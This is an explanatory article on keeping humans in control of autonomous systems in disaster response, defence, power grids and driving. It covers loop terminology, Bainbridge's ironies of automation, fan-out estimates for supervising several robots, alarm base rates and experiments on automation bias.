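# Human-in-the-loop integration of autonomous systems in disaster response, defence, energy and transport

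## What it means to put an autonomous system into a human process

An autonomous system is a machine or program that selects and carries out actions without step-by-step human instruction. Emergency services, armed forces, grid operators and transport companies use such systems in work that people already did, such as finding damaged houses, identifying targets, keeping power lines within their limits and driving. They also use decision-support tools, which rank or recommend actions but leave a person to carry them out. A mistake in this work can kill people or black out a city, so organisations usually keep a person in the process to catch the machine's errors. Sometimes that person catches them, but sometimes the person approves the machine's output with no real chance of noticing that anything is wrong.

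The safeguard is usually called "human in the loop". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the term to aviation, where the human must prevent unintended harm; to autonomous weapons, where the human authorises an attack; and to machine learning, where people's labels and corrections train the model. Specialists from these fields can therefore agree that a system needs a human in the loop but mean quite different jobs by it.

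### In, on and out of the loop

The plainest definitions come from the debate on weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, sorted robotic weapons by how much people are involved in their actions. With a human in the loop, the weapon selects targets and fires only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it selects targets and fires by itself while an operator watches and can override it. With the human out of the loop, it needs no human input. The US Defense Department's directive on such weapons calls on-the-loop weapons "human-supervised" and counts them among autonomous weapons (Human Rights Watch, 2013).

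The same positions occur in the other sectors. In a power-grid control room, software may propose ways to relieve an overloaded line, but an operator must choose one before anything on the grid changes, so the operator is in the loop. A relief drone that flies its own route while a pilot stands ready to take the controls has a human on the loop, as does an air-defence battery that engages incoming missiles unless its crew stops it. Automatic emergency braking leaves the driver out of the loop because the brakes act before anyone could intervene.

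One person can hold several of these positions at once. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) give the example of a car whose driver must confirm every lane change, may override the car's choice of route, and has no part in an emergency stop, except perhaps by adjusting its sensitivity beforehand. The label therefore applies to a particular decision, and saying that a vehicle "has a human in the loop" does not specify which one.

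Baum and Laux call a required approval a "gate" and a power to intervene a "switch". If the person does nothing, the work stops at a gate, but with a switch the machine continues. A distracted approver therefore holds up the queue, which puts everyone under pressure to approve faster, while a distracted watcher lets the error through.

Organisations tend to treat having a human in the loop as a stage on the way to having one on the loop. Nearly all the practitioners in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) regard a human in the loop as today's default, and many expect to move people onto the loop as confidence grows. One of them, speaking of the energy industry, wanted to "incrementally release the human" once the system had proved reliable. This plan relies on earlier human approvals as evidence of reliability, but they are good evidence only if the approvers were really checking.

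### What the labels leave out

Human Rights Watch recognised that a weapon could have a human on the loop but little real supervision. It classed such a weapon as fully autonomous if supervision was so limited that the weapon was "effectively" out of the loop. Requiring human approval can also provide little real supervision. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites accounts of officers who approved a targeting system's outputs in as little as twenty seconds.

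Delegates to the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons have a term for this, "nominal human control". Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, a paper for NATO from Britain's defence research laboratory, set out what a person needs if control is to be more than nominal:

- freedom to choose among all the courses of action available;
- some means of changing what the system does, either live or through limits set in advance;
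- time to take in the information, decide and act;
- an accurate enough picture of the situation;
- an understanding of the system's state and of where its recommendations come from;
- the ability to predict how the system will behave in different circumstances.

Each of these is a matter of degree. For example, a dispatcher can have a veto but very little choice if the screen shows only one evacuation route and they have no map of the alternatives.

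The list mostly covers the person and the machine, but the employer also matters. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that overseers must know they may override the system, must have trained on cases where it was wrong, and must not suffer in their careers for overriding it when managers count how many cases they clear. Someone with the time, data and legal right to refuse may still approve everything because each refusal lowers their daily count.

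Baum and Laux argue that a person whose click the system requires is in the loop however thoughtless the click, but is an overseer only if they are prepared and positioned to monitor the system and intervene. They therefore conclude, against common intuition, that a well-prepared person who monitors the system and can stop it may give better protection than a hurried person who must approve its actions. Useful control also doesn't always require a person to look at each action. Boardman and McNeish note that an enemy may jam communications, that some defences must respond too fast for a human, and that one crew may have too many machines to follow. In those cases, people can exercise control only in advance, by limiting where, when and against what a system may act. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a similar case for narrow permissions that save human attention for the decisions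 with the largest consequences.

### Four stages of a task

A second way to describe these systems is by how much of the work the machine does. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, called the level of automation. At the bottom of the scale the person does everything, and at the top the machine acts without consulting anyone. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, it gives the human a limited time to veto the suggestion and goes ahead if they don't. Baum and Laux observe that this single step changes the human's role from having to approve the action (a gate) to being able to stop it (a switch).

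Systems of the kind now in use show that machines can have very different roles in a task. Manzini, Perali and colleagues (2025, *Challenges and Research Directions*) ran a damage-mapping model on drone photographs after two hurricanes in 2024. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes GridOptions, a tool for power grids, as one of the first AI tools in a transmission control room.

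| System | Acquiring information | Analysing it | Choosing an action | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage-mapping model | Drone crews fly missions that agencies order | Software joins the photographs; the model labels each building | Emergency managers | Rescue and repair crews |
| Grid decision-support tool | Control-room monitoring and forecasts | The tool compares plans against expected congestion | The tool offers several plans; the operator picks | The operator |
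| Driverless car | The car's sensors | The car | The car, sometimes with an answer from a distant person | The car |
| Targeting system | Drones, satellites and other sensors | Software classifies possible targets | Software may propose; a person approves | Forces under human command |

Only the car automates all four stages, but having a person choose does not make the systems in the other rows safe. The damage model doesn't decide where to send help, yet a manager with two boats and its colour-coded map of buildings will send the boats to the red ones. *Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming* (Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about war, where a drone that classifies targets by itself can change what its operator decides and does next. An error at the second stage looks like a fact to the person deciding at the third.

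How much protection the person adds then depends on whether they could have reached the same judgement without the system, which is the test Baum and Laux propose. A manager who can open the photograph behind a red label passes, but one who receives only a list of addresses fails and would be as likely to approve a wrong list as a right one.

Some researchers who study control rooms criticize the four-stage model. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with David Kaber that models built on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that these models' predictions often don't match what happens in real settings. The stages are useful for locating a machine within a task, but much less useful for predicting what the people around it will do.

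### What an existing process consists of

The people in a human process already have a way of working before an autonomous system is introduced. An emergency centre, control room or military headquarters assigns roles (who watches, who decides, who may overrule whom) and works in shifts, with a handover at which one crew briefs the next. Its staff update databases of streets, power lines or units, which are always slightly wrong. Checklists set the order of steps, and some steps need a signature from the person legally responsible for them. Staff pass on corrections by radio, in the log or in conversation, as when a colleague mentions that the gauge at the bridge always reads high.

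The last item is the easiest to overlook because no organisation chart shows it, yet catching errors depends on it. In *Trustworthy Human-AI Partnerships*, Ramchurn, Stein and Jennings describe a disaster-response chain in which drones take photographs, people and image-recognition software classify them together, other people pick out places that need food, and planning software helps assign drones to deliver it. Each step can add an error, and often only the final output is visible. If a package lands in the wrong village, investigators must reconstruct who or what made each decision to find the cause. Ramchurn and colleagues suggest recording the origin of every piece of data and every decision, but acknowledge that these records become hard to analyse when a large system produces data every second.

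A new tool also competes with existing ones for attention. Grid operators already work across many screens and applications and have to connect the information themselves. The version of GridOptions that Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe is a standalone tool with its own simple interface, so it gives operators advice but also adds another interface to check.

### A flood emergency centre, before and after drones

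In an imaginary county emergency centre on the second day of a river flood, residents phone in and call-takers log their addresses. Fire crews drive until the water stops them and report by radio, and a planner marks their reports on a map. The duty officer compares the map with the river gauges, sends out boats and signs evacuation orders. When a crew finds that a street marked as flooded is dry, it radios the planner, who erases the mark. This takes a minute, because the planner made the mark and remembers where it came from.

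Now the county acquires drones and a damage-mapping model. In the version that Manzini and colleagues used, crews fly the drone, load its photographs into mapping software, and join them into one large image. They then match that image with building outlines from an existing database, run the model to label each building, and convert the labels into files that managers can open. Adding this system to the centre changes at least the following.

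- Somebody has to decide where the drone flies first, and whether it flies for the rescue crews or for the map. In Florida in 2024 the responsible agencies planned flights for their own purposes, and the model got whatever suitable images came out of them.
- The rota needs pilots, someone to run the model and someone who can read its maps, at three in the morning as well as at noon. During Hurricane Debby the drone teams could call on one mapping specialist at an emergency operations centre, who soon had more work than one person could do.
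- Images have to travel. The model needed 18 minutes for 415 buildings across the two storms, according to *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (2025), but Manzini and colleagues waited about a day each time for the images to reach them. A day-old picture of a flood may show a dry street that has since gone under, so every map needs a time on it and a rule for when to stop using it.
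- The building database acquires a new importance. The same model also processed photographs that a crewed aircraft took of flooding in Pennsylvania, and in one example there, outlines that did not line up with the image changed six labels out of seven. Someone must check the alignment before the duty officer sees the map, and the check costs time.
- Files must suit the people who open them. After Debby, on the advice of emergency managers, the researchers added spreadsheets and PDFs with street addresses to map files that few people on site could read.
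- The checklist must say what counts as confirmation of a label, including the label "no damage", which gives nobody a reason to go and look.
- The duty officer still signs the evacuation order, but now has to know whether it rests on a crew's report or on a model's label, and the log has to record which. Someone also needs the authority to hold back a bad map.
- A crew that finds water in a house with a "no damage" label can still radio the planner, but the planner did not make the label. The report must reach the map, the next shift and whoever runs the model, or the error may come back with the next flight.
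- When wind grounds the drones or the data link fails, the centre needs its old routine again, and staff who still remember it.

The problems with staffing, data links, building outlines and file formats arose in the field. The others are inferences from how such a centre works. Purchasers are most likely to miss these because they are not properties of the drone or the model.

### Four terms for what can go wrong

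Automation bias means following automated advice despite contrary evidence, or missing a problem the automation does not flag even though other evidence points to it. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley described the underlying problem as misuse, meaning overreliance on automation that leads to monitoring failures or biased decisions. The use of a related model that labelled roads after the Florida hurricanes may be an example. *A Benchmark Dataset for Spatially Aligned Road Damage Assessment* (2025) reports that practitioners inspected reported damage immediately but largely ignored roads labelled "clear". This informal observation does not show that anyone missed a blocked road, but it does show that a blocked road wrongly labelled "clear" could have gone unnoticed.

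Situation awareness is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to come next. An operator in the flood centre has it if they know that the river has topped the embankment, that the bridge behind it is therefore unsafe, and that the low streets will probably flood by evening. A screen can give the operator the first of these without the other two.

An operator's trust in a system is calibrated when they rely on it as much as its reliability in the case at hand warrants. A model with good average accuracy may still do badly on blurred photographs, so the operator has to know whether the one on the screen is sharp or blurred. Poorly calibrated trust can lead the operator to accept bad advice or ignore good advice.

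Takeover is the moment when control passes from the machine to a person. It is dangerous because the person may have to act before regaining situation awareness. In *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) debate whether driver and automation should take turns or steer together. Taking turns makes takeovers a regular part of driving.

### Who runs the process

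The labels in, on and out of the loop describe the human's place in a machine's decision. Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, distinguish systems by whether the AI or a human runs the process. When a video service chooses what to show and takes people's corrections as one more input, the AI runs the process and a human checks it, which they call human-in-the-loop. When software warns a physician who is about to prescribe steroids to a diabetic patient, the physician still decides what to do. They call this AI-in-the-loop because the AI is added to a process that would exist without it. They argue that much of what people describe as human-in-the-loop is really AI-in-the-loop.

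These terms conflict with the older ones: a grid operator who picks from a list of plans is a human in the loop by the weapons definition, but works in an AI-in-the-loop process by this one. The new distinction is still useful because it changes what counts as success. Accuracy is a sensible first measure for an AI-run process, but the measure for a human-run process is whether people do better with the tool than without it. A highly accurate damage model fails that test if its map arrives after the rescue boats have left.

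A process can also change from one kind to the other. In *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*, Cheng and Cheng (2026) describe how, as AI agents gain the ability to act, people stop taking part continuously and come in only when a rule requires it. Designers then have to specify when the system calls a person, which person it calls, what that person may do and through what channel. In the flood centre, the change could happen without anyone designing it. If the county stops sending scouts because the drone map is usually right, the duty officer still signs every order but no longer has a second source to check the map against.

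Findings about one arrangement do not automatically hold for another. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) sorted 53 papers on "human-AI teams" and found five types of team, which differ in who depends on whom, who leads and how long the team lasts. They doubt that results transfer freely between types. An experiment in which a volunteer and a program share a task for an hour may predict little about a control room where the same crew has worked with the same software for years.

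## What theory predicts about people who supervise machines

Findings about one kind of team may not apply to another, but some difficulties of supervising machines should occur almost anywhere because they come from arithmetic or from how people maintain their skills and attention. The best-known account of these difficulties is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), in which Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. She argued that the more advanced an automatic control system is, the more may depend on its human operator.

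### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge considered designers who see the operator as unreliable and therefore automate whatever they can. These designers also make mistakes, which cause faults that someone at the plant has to handle. They also leave the operator every task they could not work out how to automate. The operator loses the routine work and keeps a mix of hard or rare jobs, mainly checking that the automatic system is working and taking over when it is not.

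Taking over from an automated system requires skill with the controls. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while a novice keeps overshooting. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may handle the controls like a novice. Such a person also has trouble telling whether a swinging dial comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction. And people usually take over after something has gone wrong, when the process needs unusual handling.

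The operator also has to understand the process well enough to work out a response to an unforeseen fault. Bainbridge argued that people build this understanding by controlling the process and seeing the results, and that they recall it quickly only if they use it often. She reported a worry that automated plants relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never acquire those skills. If the worry was justified, a trial in the first year after automation will look too favourable, because the operators will still have their manual skills.

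Even an experienced operator needs to know what the process is doing now. She noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant, but an operator who has to take over suddenly can't prepare this way.

Studies of vigilance have found that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. Designers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Making the operator keep a log does not guarantee attention either, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in.

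Bainbridge's most serious objection is that monitoring a computer's decisions is an "impossible" task. An organisation installs a computer because it decides faster than a person and considers more factors. The person therefore cannot redo its reasoning in real time, and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If the organisation automated the decision because human judgement was not good enough, that same judgement is a poor standard for checking the computer's answers.

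Bainbridge's objection is too strong for some of the systems now in use, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. A grid operator who could never search thousands of switching plans may still be able to simulate one and see whether the overloaded line recovers. The objection holds where the person has no separate way to test the answer, as with a threat score that software computes from hundreds of signals. Bainbridge drew on earlier studies of industrial plants and cockpit simulators but did not estimate how fast skills fade or how many faults an out-of-practice operator misses. Later experimenters have had to measure such effects.

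### What it costs to keep operators ready

Practice can restore a lost skill. The simplest suggestion in *Ironies of Automation* is to let operators run the process by hand for a short time in every shift. The employer has to accept that the process will be less efficient and somewhat riskier during that time than under automatic control.

A simulator avoids that risk. A crude one can teach how a process basically behaves, but people can learn fast, accurate reactions only on a realistic one, which the employer has to pay for. No simulator can reproduce a fault that its builders do not know about, so instructors have to teach general ways of diagnosing unfamiliar problems. Written procedures cannot cover unknown faults either, and employers expect the operator to deal with them. Bainbridge found it ironic that employers train people to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence.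 *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends her point to training, procedures and design in general. Specialists use these measures to control variation in human performance, but few of the measures would work without that variation.

Better automation requires more spending on training, because operators who rarely deal with alarms get less practice on the job. Operators of a plant that almost never fails need the most training, but nobody sees the benefit until it does fail. An employer who bought the system to save on staff will be tempted to cut the training first.

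Some failures happen too fast for any operator to handle, however well trained. Bainbridge thought that a system should shut itself down wherever that is simple and cheap. Where it is not, as with an aircraft in flight, a person can handle the failure if the process can be left alone for several minutes while they work out what is happening. Faults that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response. She concluded that nobody should build a process if engineers cannot provide that response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

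Another remedy is to share tasks according to workload, with the computer taking on more when the operator is busy and handing work back when things are quiet. In an experiment by Chu and Rouse that Bainbridge describes, the computer stepped in when a person controlling by hand had one other task waiting, or when three tasks were waiting if an autopilot was on. This requires a running estimate of how busy the person is. The person also has to know at all times which tasks the computer is handling, or some tasks will be done twice and others missed.

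Computer assistance can also add to people's work. Ephrath reported a study in which people performed worse with computer assistance because they still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer as well. In 1972, Sinaiko observed that people let the computer do most of the assigning when loads were light but overrode it much more often when loads were heavy, which is the opposite of what workload sharing is meant to achieve.

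### How many machines one person can supervise

Much of the economic case for drones and driverless vehicles depends on one person supervising several machines. Fan-out is the roboticists' term for the number of machines one person can manage. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derived it from neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably without attention. Interaction time, which they treat more broadly as "interaction effort", is how long a person needs to get it working acceptably again.

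A robot that takes one minute of attention and then runs alone for four uses one-fifth of the operator's time, so five such robots use all of it. In general:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1

With four minutes of neglect and one of interaction, this gives 4/1 + 1 = 5 robots. The operator spends a minute on each of robots A to E in turn, then returns to A just as it stops. IoT M2M Council's *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor?* reports that researchers recommend a workload of five for remote supervisors of self-driving vehicles, but the match with this example is a coincidence because the times used here are invented.

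Designers can raise the fan-out with robots that run longer alone or take less time to instruct, though improving one can worsen the other. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that takes its orders in formal logic. It might work alone for a long time, but writing the orders could take so long that the operator gains nothing. Interaction time also tends to grow with the number of robots. Before giving an order, the operator has to pick the robot that most needs help, work out its situation and plan what it should do. Olsen and Goodrich think that having to work out the situation again at every switch between robots probably limits fan-out most, however capable the robots are.

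Nehme and Cummings (2007), in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, point out that the formula also assumes robots ask for help one at a time and get it immediately, and that the operator is never idle while a robot waits and always chooses the right robot to help. Even if these assumptions held, the five-robot schedule would keep the operator busy every second. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite studies in which performance fell markedly once people were busy more than 70% of the time. Applying that limit to the example would reduce the number of robots from five to 3.5, or three in practice.

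Cummings and Mitchell therefore add waiting time:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

A robot waits in a queue while the operator deals with another one, and it also waits when the operator has not noticed that anything is wrong. If these waits total one minute, the estimate drops from five robots to 4/(1 + 1) + 1 = 3.

To measure the waiting, the researchers had twelve people each supervise four simulated armed drones with one of four levels of computer assistance. Unnoticed problems caused far longer waits than queues did, a mean of 264 seconds against 35. Including waiting cut the predicted capacity in the busier sessions by 36% to 67%, depending on the assistance. The cut was 36% even with the most automated version, in which the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Another version highlighted busy periods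 ahead and suggested changes to the schedule. Its users became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones, and long queues built up. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough, but what happened with the scheduling version is a reason to be cautious about any tool that keeps offering its user small improvements.

The estimate is too high when every machine needs help at once. If a phone network fails and all five robots stop together, the operator starts on the first immediately, but the second waits one minute and the fifth waits four. The average wait is two minutes, so the formula gives 4/(1 + 2) + 1, or about 2.3 robots. If each problem takes three minutes instead of one, as it may when the cause is unfamiliar, the fifth robot waits twelve. Even at one minute per problem, a company that let no robot wait more than a minute would need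 three operators for these five robots, compared with one under the original formula. Driverless-car fleets have already had surges like this. *Live Document*, a survey of research on human-robot interaction, notes that fan-out is an upper bound for independent robots. A storm, a power cut or a bad software update makes robots fail together.

Estimates of how many real machines one person can supervise differ widely. Scholtz, in *The Effect of Situation Awareness Acquisition in Determining the Ratio of Operators*, considered how long people need to regain situation awareness and concluded that one operator could control two off-road driving robots. Mobility Engineering's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes a US military study in which one person supervised a hundred robots. The two figures are compatible if the supervisor of the hundred gives orders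 to groups, since a minute spent directing twenty robots works out to three seconds for each. However, that is hardly enough time to notice that a robot has made a mistake.

### Why rescue robots take more people

Rescue teams tend to count people per robot rather than robots per person. Robin Murphy, a roboticist at the Center for Robot-Assisted Search and Rescue, holds that a rescue robot needs at least two operators, according to *Live Document*. The US science-funding agency NSF says her drone crew has three people: one to fly, one to look at the pictures and one to watch for safety. Five drones would then need fifteen people if nobody worked with more than one drone, whereas the fan-out formula could put one person in charge of all five.

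The gap arises because fan-out counts only the attention needed to keep the robots running. A rescue drone flies so that someone can look through its camera, and a better autopilot does not do that job for them. *Collaboration at a Distance! TU Delft*, from Murphy's centre, CRASAR, describes the real ratio as a thousand people using the data from one robot, rather than the usual goal of one person controlling a thousand robots.

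Murphy (2015), in *Transitioning to Autonomy*, also rejects the comparison with air traffic control that people often use to justify small crews, citing her 2010 chapter with Burke on the safe human-robot ratio. Air traffic controllers supervise many aircraft, but in a crisis they advise the pilots, who are aboard and have different skills. A person supervising many drones would have to take control of any drone that got into trouble, switching from an outside view of the whole scene to the view through that drone's camera and then flying it, perhaps within five to eight seconds. Murphy considers it unrealistic to assume that people can do this. Problems in human-robot interaction accounted for half of the terminal failures in her records of robots at disasters, so adding staff does not by itself remove the difficulty.

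### When the reviewer and the machine share their data

Reviewers protect against errors only if they have a way to find the ones the machine missed. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 5% of them, or 50, are wrong. A reviewer with independent information might miss 10% of the errors and let 5 through. A reviewer who relies on the same out-of-date record as the system might miss 80% and let 40 through, even if they are just as careful.

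The number of errors that survive review is the number of recommendations, times the machine's error rate, times the share of the machine's errors that the reviewer misses. A general test of the reviewer's accuracy does not measure that share, which can reach 80% even if the reviewer is not lazy. If 39 of 50 errors come from a stale record, a reviewer who relies on the same record misses all 39. Missing a tenth of the other 11 adds about one more, for a total of about 40 out of 50.

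In the flood centre, the building database might still list a care home as a warehouse. The planning software would then give the address a low priority, and a reviewer who checked the ranking against the database would find nothing wrong. A phone call to someone in that street would expose the mistake. An analyst who approves a target after consulting the database behind the targeting software can miss an error in the same way.

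Adding a second reviewer does little to help when the record is stale. A second independent reviewer with the same 10% miss rate would cut the 5 surviving errors to about one every two rounds, but a second reviewer of the stale record would still pass the 39 errors. Fresh information would help much more. If the reviewer of the stale record could check half of the recommendations against an independent source, and the errors were split evenly between the halves, the 40 errors would drop to 22 or 23.

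To measure the reviewers' real miss rate, managers would have to plant known errors of the kind the shared record produces. They would need to do this sparingly, or tell the reviewers afterwards. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting the computer.

### Why most alarms about rare faults are false

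Good data does not rescue the reviewer when the thing to be found is rare. Suppose a drone inspects 10,000 parts of a power network and 1% of them have a fault. Its software detects 95% of the faults and raises a false alarm on 5% of the sound parts. Of the 100 faulty parts, 95 set off an alarm. So do 495 of the 9,900 sound ones. Only 95 of the 590 alarms are true, or about 16%:

share of alarms that are true = (0.01 × 0.95) / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.16

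An engineer therefore sees about five false alarms for every true one. An engineer who dismissed every alarm without reading it would be right 84% of the time but would miss every fault the system had found. Changing the assumptions one at a time shows which ones matter.

| Parts with a fault | Faults detected | False alarms on sound parts | Alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 5% | 16% |
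| 1% | 99% | 5% | 17% |
| 1% | 95% | 1% | 49% |
| 10% | 95% | 5% | 68% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 5% | 2% |

Reducing false alarms changes the engineer's experience far more than improving detection, which has little effect. The software's alarms will be mostly right when a vendor demonstrates it on a batch in which one part in ten is faulty, but mostly wrong when the buyer runs it on a healthy network.

The person has a harder problem when no alarm sounds. Of the 9,410 parts that raise no alarm, five are faulty, or about one in 1,900. An engineer who examined a thousand of them would probably find no faults and would have good reason to stop looking. The practitioners who ignored roads labelled "clear" after the Florida hurricanes were responding to the same incentive. Skipping each check is reasonable, but a few errors still get through.

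A second test helps if it is independent of the first. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, a second sensor would confirm about 90 of the 95 true alarms and only 25 of the 495 false ones, so 78% of the confirmed alarms would be true. Requiring confirmation would also mean missing about five more faults. But if dirt on the insulators causes false alarms in both sensors, the second would confirm most of the first's false alarms, for the same reason that the second reviewer did not help when the record was stale.

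### What a machine needs to be a team member

Alarms are also often badly timed. Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, argue that a rigid threshold that ignores the situation will usually trigger too early or too late. In their example, ice forms on an aircraft's wing, and the automation compensates for the uneven lift but gives the crew no sign of this until it nears its limit. The pilots then take over late, when the aircraft has become hard to control. Bainbridge had made the same complaint about industrial plants and wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously".

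Instead of more alarms, Klein and colleagues looked at what people do when they work well together. They list four requirements:

- an agreement, often unspoken, to pursue shared goals and to warn the others before dropping out, which they call the Basic Compact;
- mutual predictability, so that each member can plan around what the others will do;
- directability, meaning that members can change one another's actions as conditions change;
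- common ground, the relevant knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that the members share and keep repairing.

Keeping common ground takes effort even among people. At an army exercise, the researchers watched a brigade commander telephone a member of his staff because an important event had appeared on the shared display and he could not tell whether the staff member had noticed it. Supervisors of autonomous systems also have trouble understanding what the machine is doing. The researchers note that airline pilots have often wondered what the flight-management computer was doing, why, and what it would do next.

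In 2004 Klein and colleagues thought that no existing or foreseeable automation could enter fully into the kind of agreement people make with each other. Software can now discuss its plans in ordinary language, which removes one obstacle, but a fluent explanation makes a system predictable only if it matches what the system then does. Their requirement of predictability also counts against adaptive task-sharing, because a system that keeps adjusting to its operator is harder to anticipate, and operators may become reluctant to adjust to it.

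Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, turned these ideas into a method for designers. It starts from interdependence, which covers both what each party needs from the other and what help each could offer that isn't strictly needed. For every such dependency, the designer asks whether each party can observe the relevant state of the other, predict its actions and direct them. If a drone searches a flooded street by itself, for example, the planner may need to see which houses it has skipped because of glare, know whether it will come back for them, and be able to send it back at once. A design that specifies only how autonomous the drone is would not address these needs. An earlier article by the group, *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, criticised levels of autonomy as a guide to design because they leave out interdependence.

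In the field, Murphy similarly found that experts who looked at drone photographs missed things they would have noticed on the ground. NSF reports that when she let them direct a flight by circling places on the live video, this "visual common ground" with the drone's operator helped significantly.

Common ground conflicts with independent checking, though. A team that works from one map coordinates quickly, but its members all share the map's errors. The expert who circles a roof on the video sees the same picture as the pilot, but has knowledge of how buildings fail that the pilot and the drone lack.

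## Controlled experiments on people working with automated advice

Independent information helps a reviewer only if the reviewer looks at it. Experimenters can test whether people look by planting errors in the machine's advice, so that they know when a person should have disagreed. In one of the first direct tests, from aviation research, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999, *Does automation bias decision-making?*) gave students fully reliable instruments and a computer adviser that sometimes failed.

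### Accurate gauges that people ignored

In *Automation*, her final report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which eighty undergraduates each made eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button when the aircraft passed a waypoint on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge entered its red zone. Half also had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map could not.

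The automated aid failed to announce six of 100 events and gave a false instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41%, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3%. The aided students also obeyed an average of 3.92 of the six false instructions, or 65%, even though an accurate instrument was on the same screen. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) also reports that nearly all the pilots in a separate simulation shut down an engine in response to a false fire message, though they said afterwards that such a message alone was not enough evidence.

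Over all 100 events, students with the aid did better than those without it, with 88.7 correct responses against 83.7. The published abstract reports that unaided people outperformed aided ones, but this is true only of the twelve events on which the aid failed. On the 88 ordinary events, aided students responded correctly to 83 and unaided students to 72. The aid thus gained about 11 correct responses on ordinary events and lost about 6 on the other twelve. It did net harm if a mistake on one of those twelve was more than about 1.8 times as serious as an ordinary mistake, as shutting down a healthy engine could easily be.

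The students guessed that the aid was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so overrating it does not explain why they followed it. Telling them its real accuracy might have made them check it less. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and waypoints made more errors of both kinds.

These students had about an hour's experience with the aid and had nothing at stake. The aid also failed on 12% of events, far more often than a system an airline would buy. Professionals might check more carefully because lives depend on it, or less carefully because they almost never see a failure.

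### Recovering when the automation fails

Skitka and her colleagues compared having an aid with having none, but designers more often have to choose how much to automate. In a 2014 meta-analysis that Jamieson and Skraaning discuss, Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments, mostly on students, that each compared at least two degrees of automation. For each experiment they calculated a rank correlation, which is +1 if performance always improved with more automation and −1 if it always got worse.

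More automation tended to improve performance on routine work, while the automation was functioning, and to harm recovery, when people had to do the task by hand after it broke down. The average correlations were +0.51 for routine work and −0.34 for recovery. The trade-off looked sharpest in six experiments that compared a machine that only analysed information with one that also chose the action, where the correlations were +0.68 and −0.90.

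Only two of those six experiments measured recovery, so the −0.90 is only fragile support for letting software analyse and people choose. The method also ranked conditions by whether they differed significantly and ignored the size of the difference, so it cannot show how many more failures an operator would mishandle. Jamieson and Skraaning's doubts about predicting behaviour in real control rooms apply here too, because they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones.

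Individual experiments also differ in their results on where the harm begins. Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) found that people benefited most when the machine carried out actions for them, but recovered worse if it then failed. When the machine chose among the options, workload fell and situation awareness rose, contrary to what the meta-analysis would suggest. Performance was worse when human and machine drew up the options together than when either did so alone.

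A simulated weapons task gives some support for keeping the last step with a person. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014), a computer found and identified the target, and the participant either kept control of the weapon's release or left that to the computer too. People who kept control responded faster on a monitoring task. This suggests that they stayed more alert, but it is not evidence that they would have refused to fire at the wrong target.

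Driving researchers measure recovery as takeover time. Typically, a simulated car drives itself until an alarm sounds, and they time the driver's first movement of the wheel or brake. A quick response shows that the driver is using the controls again, but the driver may still not know whether the next lane is empty. Takeover time also depends on what the driver was doing before the alarm, so results from drivers who were watching the road are a poor guide to how drivers who were looking elsewhere will respond. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe earlier findings as mixed: some studies found lower-quality engagement, with many more glances away from the road, and some found about the same workload as in manual driving.

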